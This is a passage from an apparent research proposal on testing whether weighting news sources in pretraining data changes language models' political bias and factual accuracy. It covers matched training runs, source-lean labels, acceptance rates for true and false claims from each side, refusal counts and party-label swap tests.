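The first comparison could well show no gain. In *Taken out of context* (2023), fine-tuned models learned from their training data which of two sources was more reliable and then repeated that source's answers. The source-tagging experiments also suggest that ordinary pretraining might teach this skill. If it does, an unweighted model may already discount poor sources to some extent.

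All four models should have the same number of parameters, the same total number of tokens and the same text apart from news. Size matters because larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German voting-advice test in *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025). The answers also depended on the language of the questions, so all four models should be questioned in the same language.

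The balanced model needs a lean label for every outlet, including small ones. One possible source is DomainDemo, a dataset that scores more than 129,000 domains by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used DomainDemo alongside NewsGuard's scores. DomainDemo's Twitter data end in 2022, so newer outlets would need labels from another source.

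Training many models from scratch on different mixes is affordable if the models are small. Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive, which is true for large models. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four computing nodes with Nvidia H100 chips. Five runs of each of the four models would take at most about a week and a half of computing, even with some failures.

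Each model needs several training runs because models trained on identical text still differ by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs of each model are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points. A sensible first test would make news 20 percent of the training text, much more than in a normal web corpus. If the weights have no effect even then, they are unlikely to matter when news makes up a normal share. If they do, the researchers should repeat the test with that normal share.

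The researchers should test each model before and after fine-tuning, using at least two fine-tuning methods. A developer with less money could instead continue pretraining an existing model on the four mixes of news, but the model's original training may mask differences in the mixes' effects.

### What to measure

**Factual accuracy.** *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test, built at Google, that uses fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. The largest versions of the company's PaLM 2 agreed with trusted publishers up to 80 percent of the time. But a model trained on more text from those publishers will tend to agree with them more, even where they are wrong. Questions with answers in official statistics, court records or election results avoid most of this problem. Researchers who weight their data should report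 results for political and non-political questions separately, since an improvement in one could hide a decline in the other.

The method of Ceron and colleagues, which uses many wordings of each statement, works well for measuring fine-tuned models' stance on policy questions. Models that have only been pretrained often fail to answer, so it is better to compare the probabilities they assign to a left-leaning and a right-leaning ending of the same sentence. Results for each issue are more informative than one overall score, because a shift left on climate and a shift right on taxes would cancel out in the overall score.

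**Equal treatment of equally true claims.** This check matters most for fairness, and an overall accuracy score can miss a failure completely. Suppose a model judges equal numbers of true and false claims, with these invented results:

| Claims that favour | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| The right | 70% | 20% | 75% |

The model is equally accurate on claims that favour the left and claims that favour the right, but it accepts those favouring the left 10 percentage points more often, whether or not they are true. The researchers should therefore report each side's acceptance rates for true and false claims separately. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80 and 70 percent takes about 290 true claims for each side.

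The two claims in each pair must also be equally easy to verify and equally well known. One way to get such pairs is to take both claims from the same official report, for example one true employment figure that makes one party look good and another that does the same for the other party. People from both parties can then confirm which side each claim helps.

Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers, because a model that declines to confirm true claims from one side more often than from the other is treating the sides unequally, even if it never gives a wrong answer. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, without outside sources, answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of the claims. The model also readily wrote criticism of some controversial claims that it refused to support.

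A last variation keeps the claim the same and changes only the speaker's party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that party labels changed how models classified political statements, even when the parties were close to the centre. As a control, AlDahoul and Zaki change irrelevant details such as the speaker's star sign or favourite colour. If changing the party affects the model's answers no more than changing the star sign does, the test has found no evidence of party bias.
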